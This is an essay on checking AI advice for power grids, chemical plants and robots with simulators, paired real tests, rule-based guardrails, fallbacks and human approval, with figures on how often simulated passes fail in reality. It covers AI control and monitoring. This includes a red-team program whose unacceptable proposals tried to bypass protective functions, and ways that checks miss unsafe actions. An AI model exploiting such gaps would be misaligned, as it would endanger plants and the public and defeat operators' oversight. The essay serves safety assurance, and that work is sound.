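An equation-based simulator of a power grid benefits from tests that engineers did elsewhere, because the circuit laws it uses hold even for a switching action that nobody has tried on that grid. A neural network trained to simulate a grid from its records doesn't have this advantage unless its developers build the laws in.

Oefinger and colleagues describe the resulting weakness as an action-coverage gap. A learned simulator estimates what will happen next from the current situation and an action. It learns from the actions people took, so it has no data on the actions they avoided. If operators open one of the three lines only at night, the records may show the other two carrying 75 MW each but never 150 MW each. When an AI model advises opening a line at midday, the simulator has to extrapolate, and its prediction may look reasonable but be wrong.

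Their proposed remedy is a ladder of five levels. A learned simulator has to satisfy each level before it can move to the next:

| Level | What the developers have to show | What a pass is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The simulated world looks realistic and stable | Nothing yet |
| L1 | Different actions lead to suitably different results | Nothing yet, since the results may still be wrong |
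| L2 | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the simulator detects and refuses other cases | Valid within those limits |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether a failure comes from the simulator or from the system under test | Failures outside the limits are visible, but a pass there still doesn't count |
| L4 | Success in simulation predicts measured success in reality, within the limits | Counts as assurance evidence |

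Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to Vista and Epona, two neural networks that generate video of what a car would encounter as it drives. They used 400 clips for each, and a separate network to identify the simulated car's manoeuvre.

| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real footage (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Runs that followed the commanded manoeuvre (12.5% by chance) | 33% | 54% |
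| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested period with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was more realistic, but Epona followed commands better and for longer. Someone choosing by appearance would have picked the simulator less suited to testing a driving system. Both reached L1 but fell short of L2 because the researchers compared the simulated path with the command, not with how a real car would have moved, and didn't test whether the simulators could reject unfamiliar cases.

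Two simulators are too few to show how often realism and accuracy diverge. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the five levels are in the right order or are sufficient together. L4 requires a correlation between simulated and real outcomes. This seems too weak for a safety decision because good overall agreement can hide many missed failures, as it hid missed tornadoes in Finley's forecasts. The developers should also report the false clearance rate.

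Power-grid engineers can check equation-based and learned simulators against the same meters, so the paper's claim that they can measure only the equation-based simulators' errors seems exaggerated. The better reason to demand more evidence for a neural network is that engineers learn less from each successful comparison. If an equation-based simulator gives the right flow at 100 MW and at 140 MW, the circuit laws are a reason to expect a good answer at 120 MW and probably at 160 MW. For a neural network, engineers need to test more points in between, and they have little reason to trust it beyond the last one.

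Engineers also need evidence that the training data is suitable. NASA's handbook says to check whether there is enough of it, whether it includes abnormal as well as normal conditions, and whether it contains coincidental patterns that the network might learn. A network trained on data that is too clean may not cope with noisy measurements in service. With many commercial AI models, and even with "open" ones whose weights are public, engineers can't inspect the training data.

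### The simulator's place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case for opening the line tonight, "the action passed" is only one of the claims. Another is that the simulator is fit for this decision, and without it the pass supports nothing. The fitness claim in turn depends on several narrower ones:

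| Claim about the simulator | Evidence for it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It solves its equations correctly | Tests against known solutions | A run in which generation doesn't cover load and losses |
| Its data describe the real equipment | Ratings and relay settings that engineers can trace to the site | A survey showing that a line sags too low at 150 MW |
| The action is within its validation domain | A record of the tested conditions | No measurements near the proposed conditions |
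| Its error is smaller than the margin | Comparisons with measurements that nobody used for tuning | A recorded disturbance that it misses by more than the margin |

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building such arguments, a defeater is a doubt that could overturn a claim. Some defeaters show that a claim is false. For example, a survey might find that the lines can carry only 144 MW. Others only remove the support for a claim. If nobody can trace the 160 MW figure, it may still be right, but the safety case has a gap until someone finds out whether it is.

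A defeater can also appear after engineers have accepted the safety case, such as when a new conductor or an update to the simulator makes old comparisons irrelevant. The case should record the simulator version and equipment it depends on, so that a change to either triggers a review.

For tonight's switching, the margin on the last line is 10 MW, or about 6% of the rating on file. If the engineers know the rating only to within 10%, they can't claim that the line will stay within its limit, even if the simulated flow is exactly right. They might be able to reduce that uncertainty by surveying the line, but not by refining the simulator.

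## How often does a simulated pass hold in the real system?

A paired test measures the false clearance rate directly, by running the same case in the simulator and in the real system and comparing the two verdicts. Such tests are hard to run on a power grid or a process plant, because a false clearance could damage equipment or cut power to a city. The most detailed results come from tests on household lights, a small robot and a car on a test track.

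### Lights in a smart home

For SimVerity, the smart-home study mentioned earlier, Zhan and colleagues ran matched cases in SimuHome, a public simulator, and in a real home. In the main series, a fixed plan switched a light on or off and checked the result after a set delay, sometimes as short as 0.05 seconds. They used a camera to judge whether each real case passed. A session counted only if the camera could first distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one by a wide margin, which daylight, for instance, could prevent. They treated missing camera evidence as an abstention, not as agreement.

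SimuHome passed all 240 trials. Whether those passes were correct depended on what they were supposed to mean:

| What the pass was taken to mean | False clearances in 240 passes |
|---|---|
| The change is complete as soon as the command returns | 240 (100%) |
| The light is visibly in the right state at the moment of reading | 42 (17.5%) |
| The home's software reports the right state at the moment of reading | 20 (8.3%) |
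| The light ends up in the right state | 0 |

All 42 visible failures came from readings taken within a quarter of a second of a command to switch off, while the lamp was still going dark. The 20 errors in the reported state all came from readings at 0.05 seconds. The same passes would have been correct with a slightly longer wait before the reading.

The delay hardly matters for a lamp, but the state that software reports can be out of date for much longer. When someone switched on a television from outside the system, its reported state stayed wrong for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest cases. An AI model that relied on that report would have based its next action on the wrong state.

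Power grids have the same problem. In Spain, relays tripped plants while voltages were still rising. A simulator could be very reliable for settled voltages but very unreliable for the first few seconds of a disturbance, so engineers need a separate false clearance rate for each.

The zero in the last row also doesn't guarantee that the true rate is zero. By the rule of three, 240 clean trials put the rate below about 1.25%, and that bound applies only to lights like these in this home.

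An AI model can also make pairing difficult by choosing actions other than the ones under test. In Zhan and colleagues' simulated trials, two custom-built agents followed the declared scenario in 52% to 88% of cases. One of them reached 100% when the researchers changed its language model and the service that ran it. A planning agent followed all 32 scenarios on the real lights. Its results resembled those of the fixed plan, with 12 visible false clearances and none in the settled state.

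### Predicting which passes will fail

If false clearances follow a pattern, engineers can use past paired tests to decide which new passes to distrust. Zhan and colleagues sorted their earlier results into classes by the property checked, the stage or direction of the action, and the path the command took. If k of the n passes in a class had failed in reality, they estimated the risk as

(k + ½) / (n + 1)

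The added half keeps a small sample from producing a risk of exactly zero or one. For example, a class with no failures in 20 passes gets a risk of 2.4%. They fixed this risk profile before testing it on a path they had never measured with real devices, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In this test, the passes came from the home's own control software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The profile had no results for this exact combination, so it used the rates for broader classes.

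The test covered 36 trials in three sessions under ordinary daylight, then 96 trials in eight sessions with the curtains controlled. The lamp was visibly wrong at the moment of reading in 7 of the first 36 trials and 31 of the next 96, but it always ended up in the right state. The table gives each method's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast risk and the outcome, so lower is better.

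| Method | Ordinary daylight | Controlled light |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (assume a 1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Use one rate for each path and reading time | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Look up past delays for the same device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Use the fixed risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting the pass was the worst method both times. The risk profile did better than the path rates in all eleven sessions, but the simple lookup did better than the profile in seven of the eight controlled ones. Zhan and colleagues suggest that memorising past results works best when conditions stay the same, and that a structured profile may work better when they change. This is plausible but far from established, because the profile's advantage over the lookup in daylight could be due to chance. Six of the eight controlled sessions produced identical outcomes, so the eight together are weaker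 evidence than eight separate successes would be.

So a plain log of how each piece of equipment responded may be the better guide for a plant that seldom changes. The profile is more interesting for untried actions, but the evidence for it comes from one home.

### A second simulator and two more sites

Zhan and colleagues also replayed 160 of the real light trials in a second simulator, S5-HES. It advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it couldn't check the 40 readings taken at 0.05 seconds. Its results on the other 120 all matched SimuHome's, and both simulators passed the same 21 cases in which the camera showed the light in the wrong state.

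Requiring both simulators to pass an action would have lowered the visible false clearance rate from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120). But the second simulator didn't catch any errors. The rate would have fallen only because it returned no verdict on a quarter of the cases.

Two further sites, an office with 120 trials and a second home with 80, had no false clearances. But their cameras couldn't time changes of less than a second, so nobody could check the visible state at short delays, and that check had failed 42 times in the first home. The relays at both sites also report a new state only after the device confirms it, which prevents the software from reporting a change too early. This reporting method explains the lack of false clearances, so the result would not apply to equipment that reports a change before making it.

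### A robot and a car

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested a small wheeled robot that uses a camera to follow a track. The researchers searched in simulation for small changes to the camera image that would make the robot leave the track, then tried 60 of them on the real robot. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a self-driving car with a dummy pedestrian that hesitated while crossing the road.

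| | Simulated passes that failed in reality | Simulated failures that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 28 of 59 (47%) | 58 of 61 (95%) |
| Self-driving car | 1 of 15 (7%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

In the robot results, a simulated failure was stronger evidence of harm than a simulated pass was of harmlessness. A failure was 7.6 times as likely for a harmful image change as for a harmless one, while a pass was only 2.8 times as likely for a harmless change as for a harmful one. The 47% probably overstates the simulator's error, because the robot's real track had tighter turns than the simulated one. Each image change also ran twice in simulation, so the 120 comparisons are not independent.

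The car's lower rate rests on too few cases to show that its simulator was better. Fremont and colleagues chose seven of 1,294 simulated cases and ran each two to five times on the track. Of the five that passed in simulation, three lay close to failing cases. One of these three produced the only false clearance, a near miss in which the car's centre came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 m in the simulation. Two other runs of that case were safe, so a single track run could easily have missed the problem.

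Such tests take a lot of time and labor even on a closed track. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do about 25 runs.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Since real tests cost so much, engineers would like a small number of them to correct a large number of simulated runs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining cheap predictions with scarce measurements. Applied to a simulator, it is

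estimate = simulated mean + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. The first term is the pass rate in a large number of simulated runs. The second measures how far the simulator was off in the paired tests. The errors of a biased simulator cancel on average, provided that the pairs are a random sample of the same kind of cases as the other simulated runs. With n pairs and N further runs, the 95% interval is approximately

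± 1.96 × √(variance of (real − simulated) / n + variance of simulated / N)

Suppose an AI model's advice passes 97% of 10,000 simulated runs. Engineers also run 100 paired tests, each in both the simulator and the real system, and the advice passes 97 in the simulator and 90 in the real system. The three tests that fail in the simulator also fail in the real system, so the simulator misses seven of the ten real failures. The real pass rate in the paired tests is 7 percentage points below the simulated rate, and subtracting that difference from the 97% in the larger set of runs gives a corrected estimate of 90%.

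The difference between the real and simulated results is −1 in seven pairs and 0 in the other 93, so its variance is 0.07 − 0.07², or 0.0651. This gives an interval of plus or minus 5.0 points. The 100 real tests alone also give 90%, but with an interval of plus or minus 5.9 points. The ten thousand simulated runs therefore add about as much precision as 38 more real tests would.

More simulation would barely help. It would establish more exactly that the simulator passes 97% of cases, but the main uncertainty is how many of those passes fail in reality, and only the pairs contain information about that. A simulator that caught more of the real failures would make a much bigger difference:

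| Real failures the simulator catches, out of ten | Simulated pass rate | Corrected estimate | Real tests needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% ± 5.9 | 100 |
| 3 | 97% | 90% ± 5.0 | 138 |
| 6 | 94% | 90% ± 3.9 | 231 |
| 9 | 91% | 90% ± 2.0 | 840 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such tests. If simulated runs are plentiful, the share of real tests saved is about R², the squared correlation between the simulated and real results. In the example, R² is 0.28, which matches the reduction from 138 real tests to 100.

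The corrected 90% is the real success rate of all the advice, not the false clearance rate, which is the share of simulated passes that fail in the real system. The engineers can estimate that share only from the 97 paired passes. Seven of those failed in the real system, which gives a rate of 7.2%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 14%. The 10,000 unpaired runs don't narrow this range. If the false clearance rate is what matters, the engineers should run their real tests on a random sample of simulated passes. Even then, they would need about 300 simulated passes with no real failures to show that the rate is below 1%.

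### How much this saves on real robots

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied their version of the method, SureSim, to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They photographed about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each for the simulator. Each analysis used 60 paired results and hundreds or thousands of further simulations. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for full success.

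| Controller and task | Average real score | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, tested on many | 0.25 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, the three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | None |

The last row is the most relevant to safety-critical systems. The real robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator's few failures did not help predict which real attempts would fail. The variance of real minus simulated scores was 0.029, about twice the 0.014 variance of the real scores alone, so the correction added more noise than it removed. Any AI model that engineers would consider for a power grid should also fail rarely. Simulation can then reduce the number of real tests needed only if it predicts those particular failures, which is much harder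 than telling easy tasks from difficult ones.

The savings in the other rows also depend on treating the additional simulated objects as a random sample from the same population as the real ones, although they came from online collections.

A later version of the method weights the simulator's contribution, and engineers estimate the weight from the pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that a useless simulator can still make the results less accurate when pairs are scarce, because engineers can't then reliably estimate that its weight should be near zero. For normally distributed results, the weighted version beats real tests alone only if the correlation between simulated and real results exceeds 1/√(n − 2) for n pairs, which is 0.35 with ten pairs and 0.10 with a hundred.

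Simulation can reduce the need for real data far more when it follows reality closely. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared recorded drives with their simulated reconstructions and found correlations above 0.9. For estimating the average closest distance to another object at intersections, 138 real events plus simulation gave the same precision as 807 real events alone. That average was taken over many ordinary events, though, and is not the frequency of a rare failure.

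A high correlation can also come from comparing average scores rather than individual verdicts. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a simulator whose scores for eight robot controllers had a correlation of 0.989 with their real scores. Such a simulator ranks controllers well by average performance, but it could still pass many individual actions that fail in the real system. The paper recommends that every report state whether paired real trials exist, and how many.

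### Testing real equipment against a simulated grid

Engineers would not run 300 paired tests on a system where one failure could black out a city, but they can still test part of it for real. In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, a real device exchanges signals with a simulator that runs in real time. *Importance of In-The-Loop Testing for Model Validation* (Pourramezan, 2025) describes two kinds. One connects only control and protection equipment, with no significant power flowing. The other adds amplifiers, so that a real inverter or battery receives the simulated voltages and currents. Both use the manufacturer's actual software, including behaviour that a simplified plant model leaves out. Such a rig might have revealed why the Texas inverters shut down.

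Moritz, Kannan and colleagues built a megawatt-scale test rig for wind turbines, described in *Grid-Compliance Testing of Wind Turbines Through Virtualized Component Tests* (2026). The converter that connects the turbine to the grid is real, as is its controller, but the wind, rotor, drivetrain, generator and grid are simulated. If the generator's equations are wrong, the converter responds correctly to inaccurate generator behavior, and the test result is misleading. The rig also introduces delays and can't reproduce very fast changes exactly, so Moritz and colleagues compare simulations with and without these effects. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Simulation-Based Testing* (2025) gives methods for assessing a rig's stability, accuracy and sensitivity.

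A real device in a laboratory may also have different settings from the one in the field. In the earlier example, the field relay trips at 140 MW although the file lists 200 MW. If engineers copy the file's setting into a laboratory relay, the rig passes the same unsafe action as the simulator. Rigs also can't run faster than the equipment, so ten thousand one-minute tests would take about a week without a break.

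### Starting where a failure would do little harm

Engineers can also carry out the action on the real system, starting on a small scale. Australia connects new solar farms this way. According to ARENA's *University of Queensland Platform for Solar Farm Pre Commissioning*, a farm might stop at 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of its output. At each stop, the owner has to resolve differences between the simulated and measured responses, which the grid operator AEMO requires to agree within 10%. ARENA's *HPRX VMM Modelled vs Actual Report* (2023) describes pilot trials of a new control mode at the Hornsdale battery in South Australia before the mode was used at full scale.

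Small trials can reveal serious errors. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to find the safest conditions for a car to reverse its heading at speed, then tried the manoeuvre on a real vehicle. The real and simulated cars made the same turn, but the real one's turning rate peaked at only 40 degrees per second, compared with 208 in the simulation. Finding this discrepancy required both sets of data.

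The dangerous end of the range remains untested. In the invented grid where engineers had tuned the simulator to a single event, the simulator slightly overestimated the voltage rise in a small disturbance, so a small trial would have suggested that it erred on the safe side. But it underestimated the rise in a large disturbance by 12 kV. Each stage therefore supports only a modest step to the next, and a protection setting that acts only in a severe fault may remain untested even at 100% output.

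### Using recordings and routine operation

Recorded disturbances cover some of the severe conditions that nobody would create on purpose. AEMO's *Validation of dynamic models for distributed PV and composite load* (2025) compared simulations with measurements from three real disturbances. In almost all cases, AEMO's newer representation of rooftop solar and customers' demand fitted the measurements better than the traditional one. But a recording only shows what followed from the actions people took. If the AI model would have done something else, the recording contains no real outcome to compare with the simulated one, and engineers have to rely on the simulator again for what would have happened.

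Running the AI model alongside the operators without acting on its advice costs little and tests the model with live data, including missing measurements and late updates. But comparing the advice with what the operators did has a similar limit, because a different action isn't necessarily a worse one. *RACE* (2026), on robot controllers, points out that such comparisons penalise differences whether or not the controller could have recovered from them.

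Suppose operators who can't see the advice take the action it recommends in 700 of 1,000 cases, and nothing goes wrong in those 700. By the rule of three, the failure rate for advice that matches what operators do on their own is below about 0.43%. The other 300 pieces of advice, which experienced people didn't choose, remain untested. If 5% of them would fail, the overall failure rate is at least 1.5%.

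Operators can, however, test the simulator on every action they take anyway, by simulating it beforehand and comparing the prediction with the meter readings afterwards. At 20 actions a day, that gives 7,300 paired tests a year. If the tests were independent, a year without a false clearance would put the false-clearance rate for such routine actions below about 0.04%. The meters show only what happened, though. After opening one of the three parallel lines, an operator can confirm that each of the others carries 150 MW, but can't confirm the simulator's N-1 result for the loss of a second line unless that line is also lost.

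## What else is needed before the advice is carried out?

Even a simulator with a good record in paired tests will sometimes pass an unsafe action. Engineers therefore need further checks before the action, protection in case it goes wrong, and a way to notice quickly when the real system doesn't respond as predicted. With OperAItor, the simulated chemical plant from Imperial College London, engineers can directly compare checking advice in a simulator with checking it in other ways.

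### Five checks on the same plant

In OperAItor, a language model receives the plant's alarms and trends and proposes up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump. Vyas and Mercangöz tried five ways of deciding whether to carry them out. The first checked only that the plant could execute the commands. In the second, the same language model judged its own proposal. The third used a digital twin to simulate the next 30 minutes and accepted a proposal that would restore normal operation. If none would, it accepted the best one only if it was better than doing nothing. The fourth applied fixed rules about evidence, hazards, authority and procedures. The fifth added a 30-minute simulation to those rules.

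The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, that ended in a plant stop. With no AI model, 18 did.

| AI model | No further check | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

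The first three AI models had only 7 stops even without a further check, so most of their reduction from 18 stops came from having an AI model act rather than from the check.

The checks made more difference in the last row, where GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. This may be because frequent intervention gives an AI model more chances to do harm, but the set-up also differed in how it diagnosed faults and reported rejections. In one scenario, a drum was leaking and the unchecked AI model lowered the target for the drum's level. This drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without intervention. With the digital twin, the system reduced the feed and raised a temperature target, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

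The rules helped Llama most, perhaps by guiding it rather than by blocking bad advice. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked Llama did nothing, but with the rules it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The rules required a structured record of the evidence and reasons for each action. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that this record and the feedback after rejections may have led the small model towards a usable command. They ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

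The twin was an exact copy of the plant and also started from the plant's true state, including its faults. A real twin needs a diagnosis to identify any faults, and the program that diagnosed faults in the main series ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios.

The plant was also paused while the AI model and the twin worked. Mistral 7B with the twin took 405 seconds per decision on average. If the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails and nobody responds, the plant stops after about 414 seconds. On a running plant, an average decision would therefore leave about nine seconds to act, minus the time it takes to notice the fault, though faster hardware would leave more.

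The simulation's 30-minute horizon is another limit. When the hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity, the plant took almost three hours to stop without intervention. A 30-minute simulation ends before that stop, and it could also miss the harm from an action if it builds up that slowly.

Despite its advantages, the twin didn't change the number of stops for the three larger AI models in the main series. The hardest scenarios involved a leaking drum or a loss of cooling to the condenser. In the four with a cooling loss, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action, among those they tested, that kept the plant within its limits. When an AI model can't produce good advice, even a perfect check won't supply it. The right response is then to call an engineer or shut the plant down in a controlled way.

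### What may the AI model do?

OperAItor's rules come from a framework that Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, describe in a draft white paper. Vyas and Mercangöz are among its authors, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The framework evaluates a record of the proposed action in five steps. For the advice to open one of three parallel lines, they might work like this:

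| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The record is complete and its references are valid | It gives the number of a line that doesn't exist |
| The evidence is real and current | It cites yesterday's meter readings |
| The record identifies the hazard | It ignores the possible loss of a second line |
| The AI model has the authority, and staff have followed the procedure | Nobody has confirmed that the other two lines are available |
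| The simulated consequences are acceptable | The last line overloads after a second loss |

An action must pass every step, so a good simulator result can't make up for old evidence. The AI model can't shorten the simulated period to leave out delayed harm. Engineers also decide in advance whether the model may only advise, propose actions for approval, or act within a fixed range. Faulty sensors can reduce this authority, but the model can't increase it by arguing that the situation requires more.

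Misra and colleagues count "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid answers. This matters because an AI model can propose a harmful response even when it diagnoses the fault correctly, and requesting another measurement can be a good response when the diagnosis is uncertain.

In OperAItor, software assembles the evidence from the plant's own data. The language model's diagnosis doesn't count as evidence, because otherwise a persuasive explanation could satisfy the rules. The rules still depend on what their designers thought of. When Vyas and Mercangöz tested them with a program designed to make unacceptable proposals, the rules blocked its proposals in 12 of 20 cases. Four of the blocked proposals attempted to bypass a protective function, six lacked the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure. An action can satisfy every rule about evidence and authority and still harm the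 plant. Misra and colleagues stress that passing all five steps isn't permission to use an AI model on a real plant.

### Margins and what they cost

A margin makes the simulator reject actions that come close to a limit. Suppose an AI model proposes 1,000 actions whose true loads on a line are spread evenly between 130 and 170 MW. The line's rating is 160 MW, so 750 are safe and 250 aren't. The simulator's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 MW.

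| Margin below the rating | Unsafe actions that pass | Safe actions that fail the check | False clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 50 (7%) | 6.5% |
| 5 MW | 10 | 135 (18%) | 1.7% |
| 10 MW | 1 | 251 (33%) | 0.2% |
| 15 MW | 0.05 | 375 (50%) | 0.01% |

The first 5 MW of margin prevents about 38 false clearances but also rejects 85 safe actions. Going from 10 to 15 MW prevents one more false clearance and rejects another 124 safe actions. The extra margin may be worthwhile if a false clearance could destroy a transformer, but one of the rejected actions might have relieved an overload elsewhere.

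These figures assume that engineers know how large the simulator's errors are and that the rating is right. In the three-line example, a 10 MW margin lowers the limit from 160 to 150 MW. Opening one line puts 150 MW on each of the other two, so the action still passes, although the lines can carry only 144 MW. The margin therefore has to cover uncertainty in the data as well as errors in the calculation. No margin on line loads protects against a voltage problem that the simulator doesn't compute.

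### Old measurements and untested conditions

A simulated pass goes out of date as the real system changes. Suppose the city draws 300 MW and its demand is rising by 2 MW a minute. With one line open, the other two can carry 320 MW in total if the rating of 160 MW each is right, so the pass is valid for at most ten minutes after the meter readings. If the readings were four minutes old when the AI model received them, and the AI model and simulator take another three, the operator has three minutes left to act. Software could calculate when the pass expires and withdraw it then.

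A stuck gauge keeps sending the same wrong level with new time stamps, so checking the time stamps doesn't catch it. Comparing the change in the reported level with the flow into and out of the tank would reveal the fault.

Software should also be able to abstain when a case lies outside the simulator's validation domain. NASA permits using a simulator outside that domain with a warning, but if a system automatically carries out every action that passes, nobody considers the warning. Such a system therefore needs to stop and ask a person when the software abstains.

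Abstaining is hardest to accept in an emergency, when operators most want advice and engineers are least likely to have tested the conditions. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In OperAItor, the plant stops about 13 minutes after losing condenser cooling if nobody intervenes. So engineers have to decide beforehand who or what takes over when the simulator can't judge an action.

### Fallback and independent protection

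In *From Detection to Action*, a separate safety system takes over if the AI model doesn't produce a valid plan within a set time. Control engineers have long used a related design called Simplex, in which a trusted module lets an advanced controller operate only while a simpler, verified controller could still keep the system safe.

The switch to the fallback controller has to come early enough to keep the plant within its safe limits. Suppose a reactor must stay below 348 K, its temperature is rising by 2 K a minute, and the fallback controller needs three minutes to stop the rise, so it must take over by 342 K. If the temperature is actually rising by 3 K a minute, a switch at 342 K would let the reactor reach 351 K. The fallback therefore also depends on an estimate of the plant's behaviour, but one rate is much easier to measure and check than the behaviour of a whole plant.

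The plant also needs independent protection, which acts on measurements without relying on the AI model or the simulator. OperAItor has eleven interlocks, and the AI model can't change their thresholds or bypass them. A shutdown in the results, which the study priced at $20,000, can mean that this protection kept a bad decision from rupturing a vessel.

But an interlock can command the hydrogen vent to open fully while a fault keeps it mostly closed. OperAItor's interlocks also use the plant's true state, whereas real ones depend on sensors that can fail. On a power grid, relays protect equipment by disconnecting it, and in Spain those disconnections helped spread the blackout.

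Protection also gives less assurance if the AI model's advice triggers it often. At 20 passed actions a day and a false clearance rate of 0.56%, there would be about 41 false clearances a year. If each one triggered protection that fails once in 100 demands, the protection would fail about every two and a half years, or about every 24 years if it fails once in 1,000 demands. Engineers often rate such equipment on the assumption of at most one demand a year. At one demand a year, the same protection would fail about every 100 or 1,000 years. Having protection is therefore a poor reason to tolerate frequent false clearances.

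### Comparing the response with the prediction

Engineers can also check the advice during the action, by carrying out part of it and seeing whether the system responds as predicted. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a simulator check. In roll-to-roll manufacturing, motor-driven rollers move a continuous sheet of material through a production line, and the wrong tension can wrinkle or damage the sheet.

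A language model adjusts the controller that keeps the tension steady. Each adjustment must first pass three tests in a simulator. The motor commands must stay within limits, performance must improve, and the worst error must stay acceptable when the simulator's parameters vary over a set range. The system then applies the adjustment, measures the result and reports how it differed from the simulation to the language model, which uses the difference to propose the next adjustment.

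The "real" production line in these tests was a second simulation, although the abstract refers to a "lab-scale" system. The second simulation was deliberately given different parameters from the checking simulator, such as 50% higher friction. Tests on physical equipment are still to come.

The chosen controller had a typical tension error of 0.38 N in the checking simulator and 2.36 N on the stand-in for the real line, although the two figures may not come from identical tests. Two rounds of measurement and adjustment reduced the error on the stand-in to 1.04 N. In another test, in which the line sped up tenfold, three rounds reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 N. The measurements revealed a gap that the simulator alone could not, and the adjustments partly corrected it.

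The simulator check can't rule out unsafe deployments, because the simulator differs from the line, although Li and colleagues also state that the check "ensures zero unsafe deployments". The test with varied parameters helps only if the range includes the true values. If the simulator's friction is 10 units and engineers vary it by 20%, they test values only up to 12 and miss the true value of 15.

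Suppose an AI model advises a power grid operator to raise the total flow on three lines from 240 to 300 MW. The operator might first add only 12 MW, which the simulator predicts will raise the flow on each line by 4 MW. If a meter accurate to within half a megawatt shows a rise of 6 MW on one line, the lines aren't sharing the load as predicted. At that rate, the full change would add 30 MW to that line instead of 20. The operator should not raise the flow further until engineers know why the prediction was wrong.

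Engineers have to set the allowed difference before the test. Some actions can't be divided into smaller steps. A power line, for example, is either open or closed, so the closest equivalent is to open it when demand is low and be ready to close it again.

### The person who approves the advice

The last check is often an operator who decides whether to follow the advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight other agencies on using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It warns that operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses and lose the skills to run equipment without AI.

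There is little direct evidence about how people treat advice marked as checked by a simulator. The closest experiments involve other automated aids. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported a flight-simulation experiment in which some volunteers had a highly but not perfectly reliable aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, those volunteers responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for volunteers without an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

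Explanations don't necessarily help people judge an AI model's answer. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before accepting an answer, for instance by making their own decision first, reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But people liked the most effective designs least. Participants in that experiment were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the results may not carry over to trained operators under time pressure.

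Operators also have a difficult task because false clearances are rare. In the earlier example, 50 of the 8,870 simulated passes were unsafe actions. If an operator catches 30% of the unsafe actions and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones, 15 rejections are correct and 441 are mistaken, so only about one in 30 is right. Even a careful operator could reasonably conclude that trusting the simulator is better. CISA similarly says that operators need to understand how an AI system's false alarms compare in number with its true ones.

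A control-room display could prompt the operator to predict which line will be closest to its limit before showing the simulator's answer. It could then show the smallest margin, the age of the measurements, any untested conditions, the effects the simulator leaves out and the number of earlier attempts that failed. This would probably be more useful than a green tick, but it needs testing with operators. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

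### What rules and guidance require

In voluntary guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners treat simulation alone as insufficient. They advise operators to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production, where testing continues. They also advise operators to keep a person involved in critical decisions and to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. The agencies say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. They also note that current AI standards mostly address ordinary computer systems and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

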